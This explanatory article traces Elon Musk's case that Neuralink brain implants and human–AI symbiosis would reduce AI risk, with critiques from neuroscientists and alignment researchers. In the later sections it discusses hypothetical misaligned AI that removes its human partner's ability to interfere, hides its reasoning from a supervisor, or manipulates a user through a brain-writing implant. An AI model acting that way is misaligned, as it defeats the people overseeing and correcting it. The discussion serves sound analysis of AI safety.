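# Neuralink and Elon Musk's case for human–AI symbiosis

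## Background: AI risk, brain implants and the founding of Neuralink, 2014 to 2016

Neuralink is an American company that makes brain implants, small devices with electrodes that reach into the brain and let a person operate a computer without moving. Elon Musk, who also runs Tesla and SpaceX, founded it in 2016. Its first patients are people with paralysis, but Musk's main reason for starting it was artificial intelligence. He expected AI to far surpass human ability, thought this might go very badly, and came to believe that people would fare better if they could connect their brains to the machines at high speed. He calls this symbiosis, or merging. Philosophers, neuroscientists and AI safety researchers have disputed on several grounds that merging would help, and one well-known set of objections is older than the company.

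### Two dangers

Musk has two fears about superintelligence, meaning an AI system far more capable than any human at nearly all mental tasks. Such a system might escape human control and pursue its own goals, or it might obey only a small group, who would then hold power that nobody else could check. Musk names both fears in *Neuralink and the Brain’s Magical Future*, a 38,000-word Wait But Why blog post from 2017 that draws on long interviews with him.

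Rogue AI and a monopoly on AI are different problems, and a remedy for one can make the other worse. An AI that reliably does what its owners want avoids the first problem, but it is also what a would-be monopolist needs. Giving everyone a powerful AI breaks the monopoly, but if nobody knows how to control these systems, it also means many more of them could go rogue.

Musk's public warnings about AI first concerned machines escaping human control. At MIT in October 2014, he suggested that AI might be humanity's "biggest existential threat" and compared its developers to the man in the story who summons a demon, confident that he can control it with a pentagram and holy water. By 2016 he was also warning about people who might monopolize AI. *Elon Musk Fears A.I* (Leaf, 2017) pairs the MIT speech with an interview from that year in which Musk raised the prospect of life under a despotic computer,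 "or the people controlling the computer".

Musk's view of what to do about AI changed during 2015. When the blog Wait But Why asked him that year whether he would ever join the effort to build superintelligent AI, he replied that "we shouldn't build it", and joked that humanity would collectively win a Darwin Award, the mock prize for people who remove themselves from the gene pool. By the end of the year he had co-founded OpenAI, then a non-profit AI laboratory. He later explained that sounding the alarm had had no effect, so he would have to help develop the technology in a good way. This was a judgement about what other people would do, and his estimate of the danger seems not to have fallen at all. The case for implants also assumes that others will build superintelligence, since someone who thought the world could simply decline to build it would have little reason to connect people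 to it.

### From neural lace to Neuralink

Musk took the idea to a wide audience in June 2016, at the technology industry's Code Conference. He said that even a benign superintelligence would leave people in roughly the position of house cats, and that the best remedy he could think of was a "neural lace", a digital layer on top of the brain's own layers. The term comes from the Culture novels of the Scottish writer Iain M. Banks, whose characters live alongside machines far more intelligent than they are. Musk borrowed the goal more than the design, since the lace in the novels, as Wait But Why describes it, is an interface to the whole brain that has no mass or volume and can be teleported into the head.

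That September, in an interview with Sam Altman for the start-up investor Y Combinator, Musk argued that people are already part machine through their phones and computers, but that the connection is slow, especially from person to machine. A neural lace would make it faster, he argued, and if anyone who wanted one could have it, no dictator, human or artificial, would hold all the power.

The investment firm Social Capital dates the founding of Neuralink to the same year. The early team members introduced in Wait But Why include Paul Merolla, who had led the design of a brain-inspired chip at IBM; Vanessa Tolosa, a specialist in materials that the body tolerates; Max Hodak, who had worked on brain interfaces at Duke University; and DJ Seo, the designer of tiny ultrasound sensors for recording neurons. Their expertise suited them to building a better electrode array, but the claim that a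 better array would make AI less dangerous was Musk's.

### Reading and writing

A brain–computer interface (BCI) is a device that records brain activity for a computer to use ("reading"), stimulates the brain to put information into it ("writing"), or does both.

*High performance communication by people with paralysis using an intracortical brain-computer interface* (Pandarinath, Nuyujukian and colleagues, 2017) illustrates how brain implants read neural activity when Neuralink began. The three participants had one or two arrays of 96 electrodes in the part of the motor cortex that controls the arm and hand. Neurons there tend to fire most for movement in a particular direction, so the pattern across many of them indicates which way the person is trying to move. For calibration, two of the participants watched a cursor move by itself and attempted to move along with it, while software matched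 their firing patterns to directions. After calibration, a decoder turned neural activity into a cursor velocity every 15 milliseconds, and a second algorithm detected the pattern for a click. The system picked up only attempted movements, which it used to control the cursor as a mouse would.

Writing information into the brain is harder than reading it. The most successful example is the cochlear implant, which turns sound into pulses on the auditory nerve and lets deaf people follow speech. According to Wait But Why, it typically has about 16 electrodes, while natural hearing would need about 3,500. Deep brain stimulation, which eases the tremors of Parkinson's disease, is cruder still. The neuroscientist Flip Sabes explained in the same article why an engineer cannot record a pattern of brain activity and then play it back. Each neuron's firing depends on the neurons around it, and an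 electrode tends to stimulate a jumble of cells instead of the intended ones. Musk's symbiosis would need both reading and writing, but the speed records that people quote for implants are for reading only.

### Bits per second

Musk's case centres on bandwidth, the rate at which information passes between a person and a machine, measured in bits per second. A bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer when both answers are equally likely.

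For implants the usual test is a game. The screen shows a grid of N squares, one of them lights up at random, and the person steers the cursor to it and clicks. Pandarinath and colleagues score it as follows:

bits per second = (correct selections − wrong selections) ÷ seconds × log₂(N − 1)

Each mistake cancels one correct selection, much as a typing error requires a press of the backspace key. The "− 1" accounts for the one symbol out of N that serves as the delete key, according to *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?*, an article on the fan site ElonX. On a grid of 30 by 30, N is 900 and log₂(899) is about 9.8, so one net correct selection a second scores 9.8 bits per second. Someone who hits 50 squares and misses 5 in a minute makes 0.75 net selections a second and scores about 7.4. With only eight targets, one net selection a second scores 2.8. A finer grid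 therefore raises the score for each correct selection, but its squares are smaller.

Neuralink calls its version of the test Webgrid, and its *Play Webgrid* also includes the number of click types in the calculation. For comparison with people with healthy hands, Neuralink's *PRIME Study Progress Update* (2024) reports that the company's engineers score about 10 bits per second with an ordinary mouse. ElonX reports that the best of them reached 17.1.

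These scores have almost nothing to do with the volume of data the electrodes collect. Neuralink's first human implant collects about 200 million bits per second from its 1,024 electrodes, according to ElonX. The scores also depend heavily on the task. In the study by Pandarinath and colleagues, the fastest participant averaged 3.7 bits per second on a six-by-six grid and typed about 39 correct characters a minute. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so his typing was worth roughly 0.65 bits per second. His grid score, with the same electrodes, was nearly six times as high.

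### Bostrom's doubts

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, considered brain implants before Neuralink existed. Chapter 2 of his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which Musk recommended on Twitter that August, reviews possible routes to superintelligence, including brain implants, which Bostrom thinks are unlikely to produce it.

Bostrom's first objection is that surgery risks infection, bleeding, shifting electrodes and cognitive decline. These risks may be acceptable for someone with a severe disability, but a healthy person would want a very large benefit in return, and improving a working brain is much harder than repairing a damaged one. Healthy people can already get most of what an implant could offer by using their eyes, fingers and a screen. Bostrom estimates that the retina sends the brain nearly 10 million bits per second, which the visual cortex is very well adapted to interpreting.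 He argues that more data would not make anyone think faster unless the rest of the brain improved to match. In the extreme case, that would mean replacing nearly the whole brain with a machine, and anyone who could build such a machine would already have human-level AI that could run outside a skull.

Bostrom also doubts the value of implants that send information out of the brain. For a healthy person, he argues, an implant that picked up inner speech would do roughly what a microphone and speech-recognition software do now. Transferring knowledge directly from one brain to another would be difficult because each brain represents concepts in its own way, depending on its history. A brain might learn to use an implant's signals, as an infant's brain learns to use signals from the eyes, but Bostrom answers that a brain that adaptable could learn from the same signals shown on a screen.

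Bostrom was asking whether implants could produce superintelligence, whereas Musk wants them to protect people from a superintelligence that somebody else has built. The objections still apply, because Musk also needs the implant to do something that eyes, hands and voice cannot. He has most reason to resist the microphone comparison, which depends on speech already carrying most of what a person has to communicate. Musk thinks the brain could send information much faster than thumbs can type it.

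### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister (2024), both at the California Institute of Technology, have since tried to measure how fast that stream is. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, published in *Neuron* in December 2024, gathers nearly a century of measurements of human performance. They count the different actions or answers open to a person in a given time, ignoring variations that don't affect the task, such as how hard a typist strikes a key. The logarithm of that count, divided by the time, gives the rate in bits per second.

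| Activity | Calculation | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 1,467 digits in 5 minutes | 4.9 |
| Expert typing in English | 10 characters a second, 1 bit each | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | one of about 2⁶⁵ arrangements in 5.5 seconds | 11.8 |
| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards | one of about 2²²⁶ orders in 12.74 seconds | 17.7 |

Other rates in their survey are higher, at 39 bits per second for speech across 17 languages and 28 to 45 for reading. "10 bits per second" is therefore a round number for a range of about 5 to 50. Even the top of that range is tiny compared with the senses, which take in around a billion bits per second.

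The Rubik's Cube is the important example for testing Musk's claim that slow fingers are the bottleneck, because blindfolded solvers take in all the information before they start moving the cube. If the hands were the bottleneck, looking at the cube should take far less time than solving it, but competitors spend about the same time on each.

Zheng and Meister use the term "the Musk illusion" for the feeling that we can do many things at once. People have this feeling because they could do any of a thousand things in the next second, but in practice they do them one after another. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate through an implant at about 10 bits per second, and suggest that he use a telephone instead.

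Some neuroscientists think the count leaves too much out. Britton Sauerbrei of Case Western Reserve University told The New York Times (2024) that including the unconscious signals for standing, walking or recovering from a trip would give a vastly higher rate. But he found the argument nearly airtight for conscious tasks, and those are the relevant ones when a person tells an AI what they want.

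A different complaint comes from Paradromics, a rival implant maker with an obvious interest in high data rates. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Angle calculates that even a crude description of posture, with 14 groups of joints in ten possible positions each, updated ten times a second, takes about 465 bits per second. He adds that a slow decision may still need a detailed recording, just as a speed camera needs a sharp image to capture a short licence number. This is a good argument for more electrodes and for giving patients back the experience of moving and seeing, but it does little to support the idea that people have far more to say than they can express through speech.

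*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) is more open to Musk's view. It argues that the existing estimates all come from people acting through a natural body on a fixed task, so a faster inner stream of plans or meanings remains possible, and its size is an open empirical question. Jiang nevertheless doubts that the gains would be very large, because brains evolved to control bodies at the speed of muscle, and a person must still select and confirm which of the many decodable states they mean to express.

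The cube and card results are evidence against a hidden fast stream, but they do not rule it out, because the contestants still had to give their answers by hand or voice. If there is no such stream, even a perfect implant for reading brain signals would help a healthy user little. Typists in a Finnish study cited by The New York Times averaged 51 words a minute, or about 4 bits per second by Zheng and Meister's method. Reaching 10 bits per second would a little more than double their speed, and ordinary speech at 160 words a minute is already at 13.

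## Musk's argument for symbiosis, 2017 to 2023

Musk first set out his case in detail to Tim Urban, the writer behind Wait But Why, for the April 2017 essay. Urban plainly admires Musk, but said in Next Big Idea Club's *Elon Musk Wants Us All To Be Cyborgs* that he had never taken money from him, and that he let Musk's companies read his posts in advance only to catch errors and trade secrets.

### The argument in five premises

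Musk's reasoning is spread over several chapters of the essay. Put in order, it runs roughly like this:

1. AI will surpass human abilities by a wide margin, and nobody can stop others from building it.
2. An AI that is separate from people, and far more intelligent than they are, is more likely to turn on them.
3. AI stays separate because people communicate with it so slowly.
4. A fast enough link to the brain would end the separation. The AI would become a "tertiary layer" of the mind, related to the cortex as the cortex is to the limbic system.
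5. If everyone who wanted such a link had one, billions of human–AI pairs would decide the future together.

Musk's evidence that AI would overtake people came from games. AlphaGo, Google's Go-playing program, had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in four games out of five, and about a year later it was beating the best players every time. Musk expected AI to master video games such as Dota 2 next, because they differ from Go mainly in allowing many more possible moves, and he told Wait But Why that reality allows the most.

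Musk has complained since 2016 that human output is slow, and he says it has got worse because people who used to type with ten fingers now peck at phones with two thumbs. In a 2019 discussion with Jack Ma of Alibaba, described in Brown's *Elon Musk says Neuralink could bring A.I. 'superintelligence' to the brain*, he compared human speech, as a computer would hear it, to whale sounds. On this view, an AI would have little reason to wait for humans and would go its own way.

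Musk thought a neural interface could beat thumb-typing "by many orders of magnitude", but a chart by the neuroscientist Moran Cerf in Urban's essay gives the speed of thinking itself as 30 bits per second. The typists in the Finnish study managed about 4, so on Cerf's estimate a link that captured all thought would be seven or eight times faster, less than one order of magnitude. It would also be slower than speech, which Zheng and Meister put at 39 bits per second.

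Musk would probably answer that counts of this kind miss whatever language leaves out. He told Urban that a speaker compresses concepts into words and a listener unpacks them, losing detail along the way. His example was a bouquet of flowers, which he could picture clearly but would need a great many words to describe even approximately. He seems right about the bouquet, but it is less clear that an AI needs this sort of detail to find out what somebody wants.

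Musk divides the existing mind into the limbic system, which produces drives and emotions such as hunger and fear, and the cortex, which reasons and plans. He counts phones and computers as a third, or tertiary, layer that people already have, and argues that an implant would make AI feel as much a part of the person as the other two. Nobody says "my limbic system is hungry", and by the same logic people who solved a problem with the AI would feel that they had solved it themselves. "It's not some thing that you offload to, it's you," Musk told Urban, who admitted that he could grasp the idea only for moments at a time.

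In *Elon Musk*, a November 2019 episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, Musk gave his clearest explanation of why a superintelligence in this position would be safe. He said the cortex spends much of its effort keeping the limbic system happy, even though the cortex is far more intelligent. His example was the enormous amount of thought people put into sex with no intention of having children. He concluded that in the brain "the dumb thing controls the smart thing", and that a digital layer might serve the cortex in the same way.

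The danger Musk describes comes from an AI with the wrong goals, and apart from this comparison, he gives hardly any reason to think that exchanging information with people faster would correct those goals. Critics later made this gap one of their main objections.

### Safety, relevance and power

Musk tends to present symbiosis as one remedy for one problem, but he makes three claims for it, and they can come apart.

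Musk argued that symbiosis would make AI safer, because an AI joined to a person is no longer "other" and so has less reason to harm people. He also argued that people who merge with AI will still matter, instead of becoming like house cats, the comparison he used in his 2016 talk, although he told Urban that even a house cat's position would be "a good outcome". His third argument, which he had already made to Altman, was about power. If anyone can have such a link, nobody can rule everyone else.

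A fast link to AI might help someone keep up at work and stay relevant without making them safe, because the AI could still pursue its own goals. The relevance claim is also the only one that still applies if alignment succeeds and power is widely shared, since people might have nothing to contribute even then.

OpenAI was meant to help distribute power. In Urban's telling, the laboratory would publish its breakthroughs so that competitors could build on them and no inventor would get far enough ahead to stop everybody else. When the first very powerful AI arrived, thousands of others would be close behind, built by different people for different purposes. Musk drew an analogy to Superman, saying there would be no problem if everyone came from the planet Krypton, but a single Superman with Hitler's personality would be a serious one.

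Urban recognized that published research also helps malicious developers, and that openness does nothing to keep an AI under control once it is built. Neuralink was meant to address the problem of control. OpenAI would spread the technology, and the implants would tie each system to a particular person's wishes. Musk argued that AI would then do what a large number of people wanted, to the extent that it was "linked to human will".

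The implants also depend on OpenAI's half of the plan, wide access to AI, because without it they would connect people to an AI owned by someone else. Urban imagines each person paired with a personalised AI in the cloud, and whoever runs the cloud would have considerable power over the people connected to it.

### Thinking speed and timing

Urban worried that the link might not change enough, because even with an implant covering the whole brain, a computer would still think enormously faster than the person attached to it. Musk granted that the link wouldn't solve every problem, but replied that more bandwidth would "make it better". He called the idea "directionally correct" and asked why anyone would go in any other direction.

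This is a retreat. Musk had also told Urban that at very low bandwidth integration with AI is "kind of pointless", which suggests that a link has to reach some minimum speed, which he did not specify, before it protects anybody. If so, an implant could be much faster than a phone and still do nothing about the danger from AI. "Directionally correct" is a weaker defence of a safety measure that may only work above a threshold than of a faster keyboard, where any gain in speed is useful.

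Musk also said that superintelligence must not arrive too long before the merged interface. He had therefore chosen implants over genetics, because a child takes twenty years to grow up and "We just don't have that amount of time." Two years later he told the Lex Fridman Podcast that the interface should come before the singularity, the point at which superintelligence makes the future very uncertain, "or at least not long after it". This put Neuralink in a race against AI developers, including the laboratory that Musk had helped to found. If Neuralink lost by a wide margin, people would face the separate, superior AI that he feared, and his argument offers them no protection until the interface arrived.

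In 2017 Musk expected people without disabilities to be able to use a brain interface in "about 8 to 10 years", or between 2025 and 2027. He said this depended heavily on regulators and on how well the devices worked in patients. Neuralink planned to bring its first medical product, for severe brain injuries, to market in about four years.

Other figures in the Wait But Why essay make Musk's forecast look very optimistic. Neuralink's team suggested that an interface able to change the world would record a million neurons at once. The most anyone could then record was about 500, and that number had been doubling every 7.4 years. At that rate, it would reach a million near the end of the century. If it instead doubled every 18 months, as the number of transistors on a chip once did, it would reach a million in 2034. Urban also heard that 100,000 neurons would be enough for many useful devices,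 a number that would be reached in about 2028 at the faster rate. Musk's forecast did not strictly require either number, since healthy people might want something simpler, but his argument about AI presumably did require something on this scale.

Antonio Regalado called the timeline "pure malarkey" in *With Neuralink, Elon Musk Promises Human-to-Human Telepathy. Don't Believe It*, published in MIT Technology Review soon after Urban's essay. He compared it with the record of NeuroPace, which started in 1997 and won approval for its epilepsy implant in 2013. Epilepsy is a serious illness for which brain surgery is already common, whereas implants for healthy people would need extraordinary evidence of safety. The magazine knew of only one healthy person who had received a brain implant, a scientist who experimented on himself in Central America and suffered life-threatening complications.

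Regalado objected to the dates and the missing engineering, but he did not think the whole idea was crazy. Software already completes words for people who type by brain signals, and he could imagine an AI that completed thoughts in a similar way.

The neuroscientist Kenneth Shepard of Columbia University pointed out in Axios' *Elon Musk's plan to merge with AI* (2019) that the US Food and Drug Administration wants an implant's benefits to far outweigh its risks, which favours treatments for blindness or paralysis. Christof Koch, a neuroscientist at the Allen Institute for Brain Science, went further. He told Kahn and Vanian (2022), in *Inside Neuralink, Elon Musk’s mysterious brain chip startup*, that the agency was unlikely ever to approve implants for healthy people. This standard is a particular problem for Musk's argument because the benefit he cares about most, a lower risk from AI,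 would go to humanity at large, while the patient bears the surgical risk.

Koch was equally doubtful about writing to the brain. Surgeons can produce vivid hallucinations or intense guilt by stimulating a small area, but if they move the probe by a millimetre, the patient may feel nothing or something different, and nobody understands why. Tim Harris, who designs electrodes for animal research, said in the same investigation that an interface to the whole brain might take hundreds of Neuralink's implants, and he wondered how many holes a person could tolerate.

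### Changes of emphasis, 2018 to 2020

Musk kept all the parts of his argument over the next few years, but he did not always lead with the same one. In a 2018 television interview, which Axios reported in *Elon Musk*, he led with the concentration of power. He said the long-term aim was symbiosis, to achieve "a sort of democratization of intelligence" so that governments and large corporations would not hold a monopoly. He thought this was "probably on the order of a decade" away. A year earlier, he had given about the same estimate for when healthy people would start using implants at all, so his forecast had, if anything, become bolder.

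By Neuralink's public launch in San Francisco in July 2019, Musk's main argument for symbiosis had become that it would keep people relevant. Verdict quotes him as warning that "Even in a benign AI scenario, we will be left behind", and that a fast interface would give people "the option of merging with AI". Making the merger optional fits this argument, because each person can decide whether keeping up is worth an operation. It fits the safety argument less well, because an AI that nobody has merged with would be as separate from people as before.

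The launch also set the order in which Musk presented his goals. Euronews (2019) reported that he began with treating brain disorders, then moved on to preserving and enhancing the brain, and then to creating "a well-aligned future". Neuralink had already named medicine as its initial goal in 2017. Starting with medicine was practical because patients had more reason than healthy people to accept surgery, and Musk expected treatments to fund the company. The prototype had up to 3,072 electrodes, according to Scientific American, and was still far from the million neurons in the team's long-term ambitions.

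When Lex Fridman interviewed him that November, Musk again put safety first and was noticeably less confident about his own solution. Fridman asked him which of three ways to escape harm from AI was most promising: research on AI safety, settling other planets, or merging with AI. Musk first pointed to the lack of investment in safety, then called for a government agency to oversee AI, as other agencies oversee drugs and aircraft. He feared it would come too late, because governments usually create such agencies years after a disaster.

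Musk told Fridman that medical uses would be "steps to address the existential risk", and that people should join a digital superintelligence because they could not beat it. He said only that the chance of success was "above zero percent". Joking about a line from the film *Dumb and Dumber*, he suggested that the odds might improve from one in a million to one in a thousand, and eventually to one in ten, if Neuralink progressed quickly enough.

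In the interview, Musk also said he wanted a robot to perform the surgery, much as machines perform laser eye surgery. He wanted a large number of people to determine the future, and there are too few neurosurgeons to operate on a large population. He thought the machine would have to do nearly all the adapting, since the brain is "not that plastic". His plan partly avoids Bostrom's point that a brain able to learn an implant's signals could learn the same signals from a screen, because the software would learn the brain's code instead.

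In August 2020 Musk showed off an implanted pig called Gertrude. *'Three little pigs'* (Bellon, 2020) lists conditions that Neuralink hoped to help with, including dementia and spinal cord injuries, before the ultimate aim of fusing people with AI. The demonstrations showed implants reading signals from the pigs' neurons, which appeared on a screen and which software used to predict the position of a pig's joints as it walked on a treadmill. Musk nevertheless described the project as important "from an existential threat standpoint" (*Musk shows off merging of brains and machines*, Dawn, 2020). By then the medical work had results to judge it by, but the claim about AI still relied on the reasoning from 2017.

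### Did the aim of merging shape the implant?

Not everyone at Neuralink shared Musk's priorities. "Each of the cofounders wanted something different," Tim Hanson, a member of the founding team, told Kahn and Vanian. Hanson leaned towards basic science and others towards treating disease, while Musk saw medicine as one part of a project that ultimately aimed to build a device for able-bodied people. Musk and Neuralink did not respond to the reporters' requests for comment.

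In an investigation Vox published in October 2023, former employees and outside experts told Samuel (2023) that Neuralink had pushed an unnecessarily invasive and potentially dangerous kind of implant to advance Musk's goal of merging with AI. They alleged that it could damage the brain and apparently had done so in test animals. Four former employees described an approach through the blood vessels that the company had dropped. Hirobumi Watanabe, a former employee, believed that Neuralink had put bandwidth first because Musk wanted a general-purpose interface for merging with AI. Neuralink did not respond to Vox. The company was then recruiting paralysed volunteers for its first human trial, which the FDA had permitted in May 2023, two years after Musk had hoped to have a medical product on the market.

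Some of this fits what Musk told Urban in 2017, that the least invasive method would be a device that enters through an artery, like a heart stent, and unfolds near the neurons. Synchron, a rival company, built a similar implant that reaches the brain through the jugular vein. Kahn and Vanian report that it can help people who have lost the use of their arms to move a cursor. For that purpose, at least, patients did not need threads in the brain tissue.

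But patients may want more than a cursor. Angle argued for high data rates at Paradromics as a way to restore movement and sight, and a company with no interest in superintelligence could put many electrodes in the brain for those reasons. There is strong evidence that Musk wanted bandwidth in order to merge humans with AI, but the claim that this goal decided the design rests mostly on the judgement of people who had left Neuralink. If they are right, Neuralink was asking its first volunteers to accept extra surgical risk as part of a plan to protect other people from AI.

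## Replies from AI safety researchers and philosophers, 2017 to 2025

For several years AI safety researchers answered Musk mostly in passing. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the leading textbook on AI, discusses merging with AI in his book *Human Compatible* (2019) alongside other supposedly easy fixes, such as switching a dangerous AI off or keeping it in a box. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) summarizes his verdict on merging as "Sounds hard." Luke Muehlhauser, who works on AI risk, responded to Musk in 2021 by citing Bostrom's chapter on implants.

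The fullest collection of arguments on both sides is *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment* (2021), an essay by the pseudonymous niplav on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with AI safety researchers. niplav, who says they are neither a neuroscientist nor an alignment researcher, wrote it after asking online for a proper statement of the case for implants and being offered nothing better than Urban's essay on Neuralink. niplav thought Muehlhauser's citation of Bostrom did not settle the matter either, because the cited chapter is not about alignment.

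niplav treats a powerful AI as a maximiser, a system that pursues some goal as far as it can, because nobody has a satisfactory mathematical description of the alternatives. This assumption matters for much of what follows.

### What would merging consist of?

niplav could find no clear account of what it would mean to merge with an AI, and was worried that Musk had founded a whole company on "a vision that has no clearly articulated path to success". The essay therefore tries out some possibilities. The AI might propose outcomes, read from the person's brain how desirable each one is, and look for ways to bring about the favourites. People might take over whichever part of the AI's thinking is likeliest to go wrong, such as long-term planning, and leave it only the next few steps. Or the person might simply be able to override what the AI does.

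These are more definite than anything Musk had offered, but a person could do most of them at a keyboard. The main reason niplav doubts implants is that they speed up the interaction between people and AI without adding a new kind of interaction that would make the AI safe. If an implant makes a supervisor twice as fast and the AI then becomes twice as capable, the supervisor loses the advantage.

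The same arithmetic works for larger gains. If an AI's capability doubles every T months, a link that makes its supervisor k times faster gives the supervisor another T × log₂(k) months. With a doubling time of one year, the roughly eightfold gain over typing that Cerf's estimate allowed would give three years, and a thousandfold gain about ten. The calculation is only illustrative, since nobody knows how to measure supervision and capability on one scale. Still, three years could help researchers a great deal if they were close to solving alignment. Musk's defence that more bandwidth is "directionally correct" is defensible as a claim about gaining time, but somebody would still have to solve alignment.

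niplav suggests a possible exception, in which a person with an implant might follow an AI's thinking as it happens and notice attempts to hide something. A keyboard user couldn't do that at the AI's speed. But interpretability researchers would first have to translate the AI's internal workings into concepts a person can grasp. niplav expects those workings to become more alien as the systems improve. The person would also have to absorb the translation, and Zheng and Meister's measurements give little reason to expect that to be much faster through an electrode than through the eyes.

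### Who would be in control?

Musk expected a merged AI to behave well mainly because of his comparison with the limbic system, whose drives the more intelligent cortex works to satisfy. niplav calls the comparison leaky, because the limbic system is not a smarter optimiser with goals different from the cortex's. People getting along with their own drives is poor evidence of how they would get along with something much smarter.

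Strictly speaking, this doesn't address the version Musk gave Fridman, in which the AI acts as the cortex and the person as the limbic system. But the cortex and the limbic system developed together in one body, and neither can leave, whereas developers would build the AI separately and attach it later. They would need some other way to make it care about pleasing its owner, and finding one is the alignment problem. Musk's example of sex without any intention of having children also weakens his case. The sex drive evolved because it led to children, and the cortex has found ways to satisfy it while avoiding them. An AI that served people in the same way might keep them gratified while defeating most of what they care about.

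A misaligned maximiser would also have a reason to remove its human partner, or at least the partner's ability to interfere, because someone who can change its plans stands in the way of its goal. niplav concludes that merging can help only if the AI is already aligned or is not a maximiser. Musk thought an AI was more dangerous when it was separate from people, but on niplav's account a misaligned AI has most reason to act against the person who can change its plans. The objection is weaker for systems with limited goals, though niplav regards the exact description of such a system as an open problem.

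An implant that writes to the brain would give an AI a direct way to manipulate the user. People have long experience of resisting manipulation through speech, but not of resisting an attack on their neurons. niplav thinks that even a connection limited to a few bits and a few regions might not be safe, because the brain does not divide neatly into separate parts. Such a connection would also be less useful. A read-only implant would avoid this danger, although the AI would still learn about human psychology faster. But Musk's symbiosis requires data to flow in both directions, and the risk grows with the amount sent into the brain. Koch's point that surgeons cannot predict what stimulation will do suggests that precise hijacking and useful writing to the brain are both a long way off.

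Human–AI pairs would also have to compete with AIs working alone. While the AI is the weaker partner, its limits hold the pair back, but once it is better than people at most of the task, the human slows the pair down. Someone who runs the same AI without a human then gets faster results, and niplav expects the pairs to lose. Governments could forbid AI to act alone, but then the law would be protecting people, and the implant would only make the law easier to follow.

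niplav also points out that the researchers who make AI more capable could buy implants as easily as those who make it safer. If both groups speed up equally, the danger arrives sooner and nobody is better prepared. The essay does describe a way around this, in which a company such as Neuralink gets far ahead and supplies its devices only to organisations working on alignment. Musk could hardly adopt it, because his argument about power depends on anyone who wants an implant being able to have one.

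### Brain data for alignment research

Despite all this, niplav finished the essay slightly more favourable to implants than before, and estimated the expected value of implant research for alignment to be about 1.5 times higher, though without thinking much about the number. Other approaches, especially interpretability, still seemed to niplav a better use of effort.

The philosopher Robert Long's *Using Brain-Computer Interfaces to get more data for AI alignment* (2021) discusses how brain interfaces could help alignment research by supplying better information about people. Long distinguishes this from two other ways the interfaces might matter, which are enhancing human intelligence and enabling a merger with AI. He takes this three-way division from an unpublished draft by Borg and Sandberg.

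AI developers train their systems on what people write and which answers people approve of. This leaves out nearly everything that happens in those people's heads. Long relays several ideas for using brain data, most of them from the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger. A system that learns to imitate people could learn from their brain activity as well as their sentences, and might then reach its answers in a more human way. A person judging an AI's answer could supply a detailed reaction instead of a yes or no. Brain data might also help to narrow down what people value, even if no part of the brain contains a readable list of values.

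These ideas require only reading brain signals, and Long thinks that existing devices worn outside the skull might be enough. They also avoid the objection that people have only about 10 bits per second to express. Zheng and Meister counted only the choices that mattered for a task, but a developer might want to record a moment of disgust that never affects the answer. It is unclear whether the signals would be good enough to use. Someone would have to work out which patterns mean disgust and which mean amusement, and a commenter on Long's post noted that some of the relevant regions lie deep in the brain. Long leaves open whether any of this would work better than asking people to rate answers from 1 to 10.

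Russell's own research shows that more data can also fail to help. He proposes building AI that treats a person's orders as evidence of what they want but remains uncertain about what that is. Slate Star Codex explains that when the owner reaches for the off switch, such an AI infers that it has misunderstood and stops. An AI that could predict its owner perfectly would have no such reason to defer. That would be harmless if its picture of the owner were right, but Russell gives the example of a robot whose picture is wrong. It has learned that someone values a paperclip at 80 cents, when she actually values it at 80 cents on weekends and 12 cents on weekdays. If the robot never considered that the value might depend on the day, collecting more evidence cannot correct its mistake.

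In January 2023, 16 technical researchers and specialists spent two hours comparing ways neurotechnology might help with AI alignment. According to *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023*, they sorted the proposals into six groups: extracting human knowledge with brain interfaces, enhancing people, studying how humans form values, "cyborgism", emulating whole brains on computers, and using brain signals as a reward for training AI. Small groups then ranked these by feasibility, development time, and benefit to alignment if they worked. The approaches ranked highest for benefit also tended to be ranked the least feasible and the slowest to develop.

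Cyborgism, which mixes human and AI thinking and comes closest to Musk's symbiosis, did worse than expected from that pattern. Participants thought it would be slow and difficult, without enough benefit to make up for it. A two-hour exercise is weak evidence, and the organisers had to rank the costs themselves because nobody volunteered. But the participants were interested enough in the idea to attend, and they too feared that the hardware would arrive after the AI it was meant to make safe.

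One reason for the delay, raised in the discussion under the workshop's report, is that implants destroy neurons. Meister, who co-wrote the 10-bits paper, uses a "butcher number" for how many neurons a device destroys for each one it records. It is about 200 for the Utah array, a standard research implant, and about 2.5 for the newer Neuropixels probe. At those rates, recording the million neurons that Neuralink's team hoped for would destroy between 2.5 million and 200 million others.

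### Smarter people instead of merged people

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on AI risk, puts some hope in changing the human brain. In a 2023 interview he said that researchers would not solve alignment within a few years, and that a sane planet would shut down AI development and work on making people more intelligent, so that they might solve it. He called this a "Hail Mary", and his suggestions ranged from brain scans that teach people to notice when they are rationalising to running copies of human minds on computers.

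Yudkowsky prefers enhancing humans to building a superintelligence because an enhanced human starts with a mind very like other people's, and quite possibly with the kindness one would hope for. He expects side effects from pushing people far beyond the normal range, but thinks this is much less dangerous than an AI whose motives nobody understands.

Musk's and Yudkowsky's purposes are easy to confuse because an implant could serve either one. Musk wants to connect people to a superintelligence. Yudkowsky wants people to become capable enough to make one safe before anybody switches it on, so his plan does not involve connecting them to a misaligned AI. They also disagree about what is politically possible. Musk turned to implants because he thought nobody could stop AI, while Yudkowsky's plan requires AI development to stop for long enough to enhance people, and he was not optimistic that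 it would.

Without such a halt, enhancement looks likely to come too late. The LessWrong post *We have to Upgrade* argues that even a controllable AI would give awful people far more leverage, that there is no good outcome unless humans become superintelligent too, and that companies like Neuralink are a step towards this. In *Comment on ‘We have to upgrade’*, Carl Shulman (2023) agreed that enhancement could help with alignment if enough people had it before artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people in all areas) arrived, but he expected the available methods to achieve very little by then.

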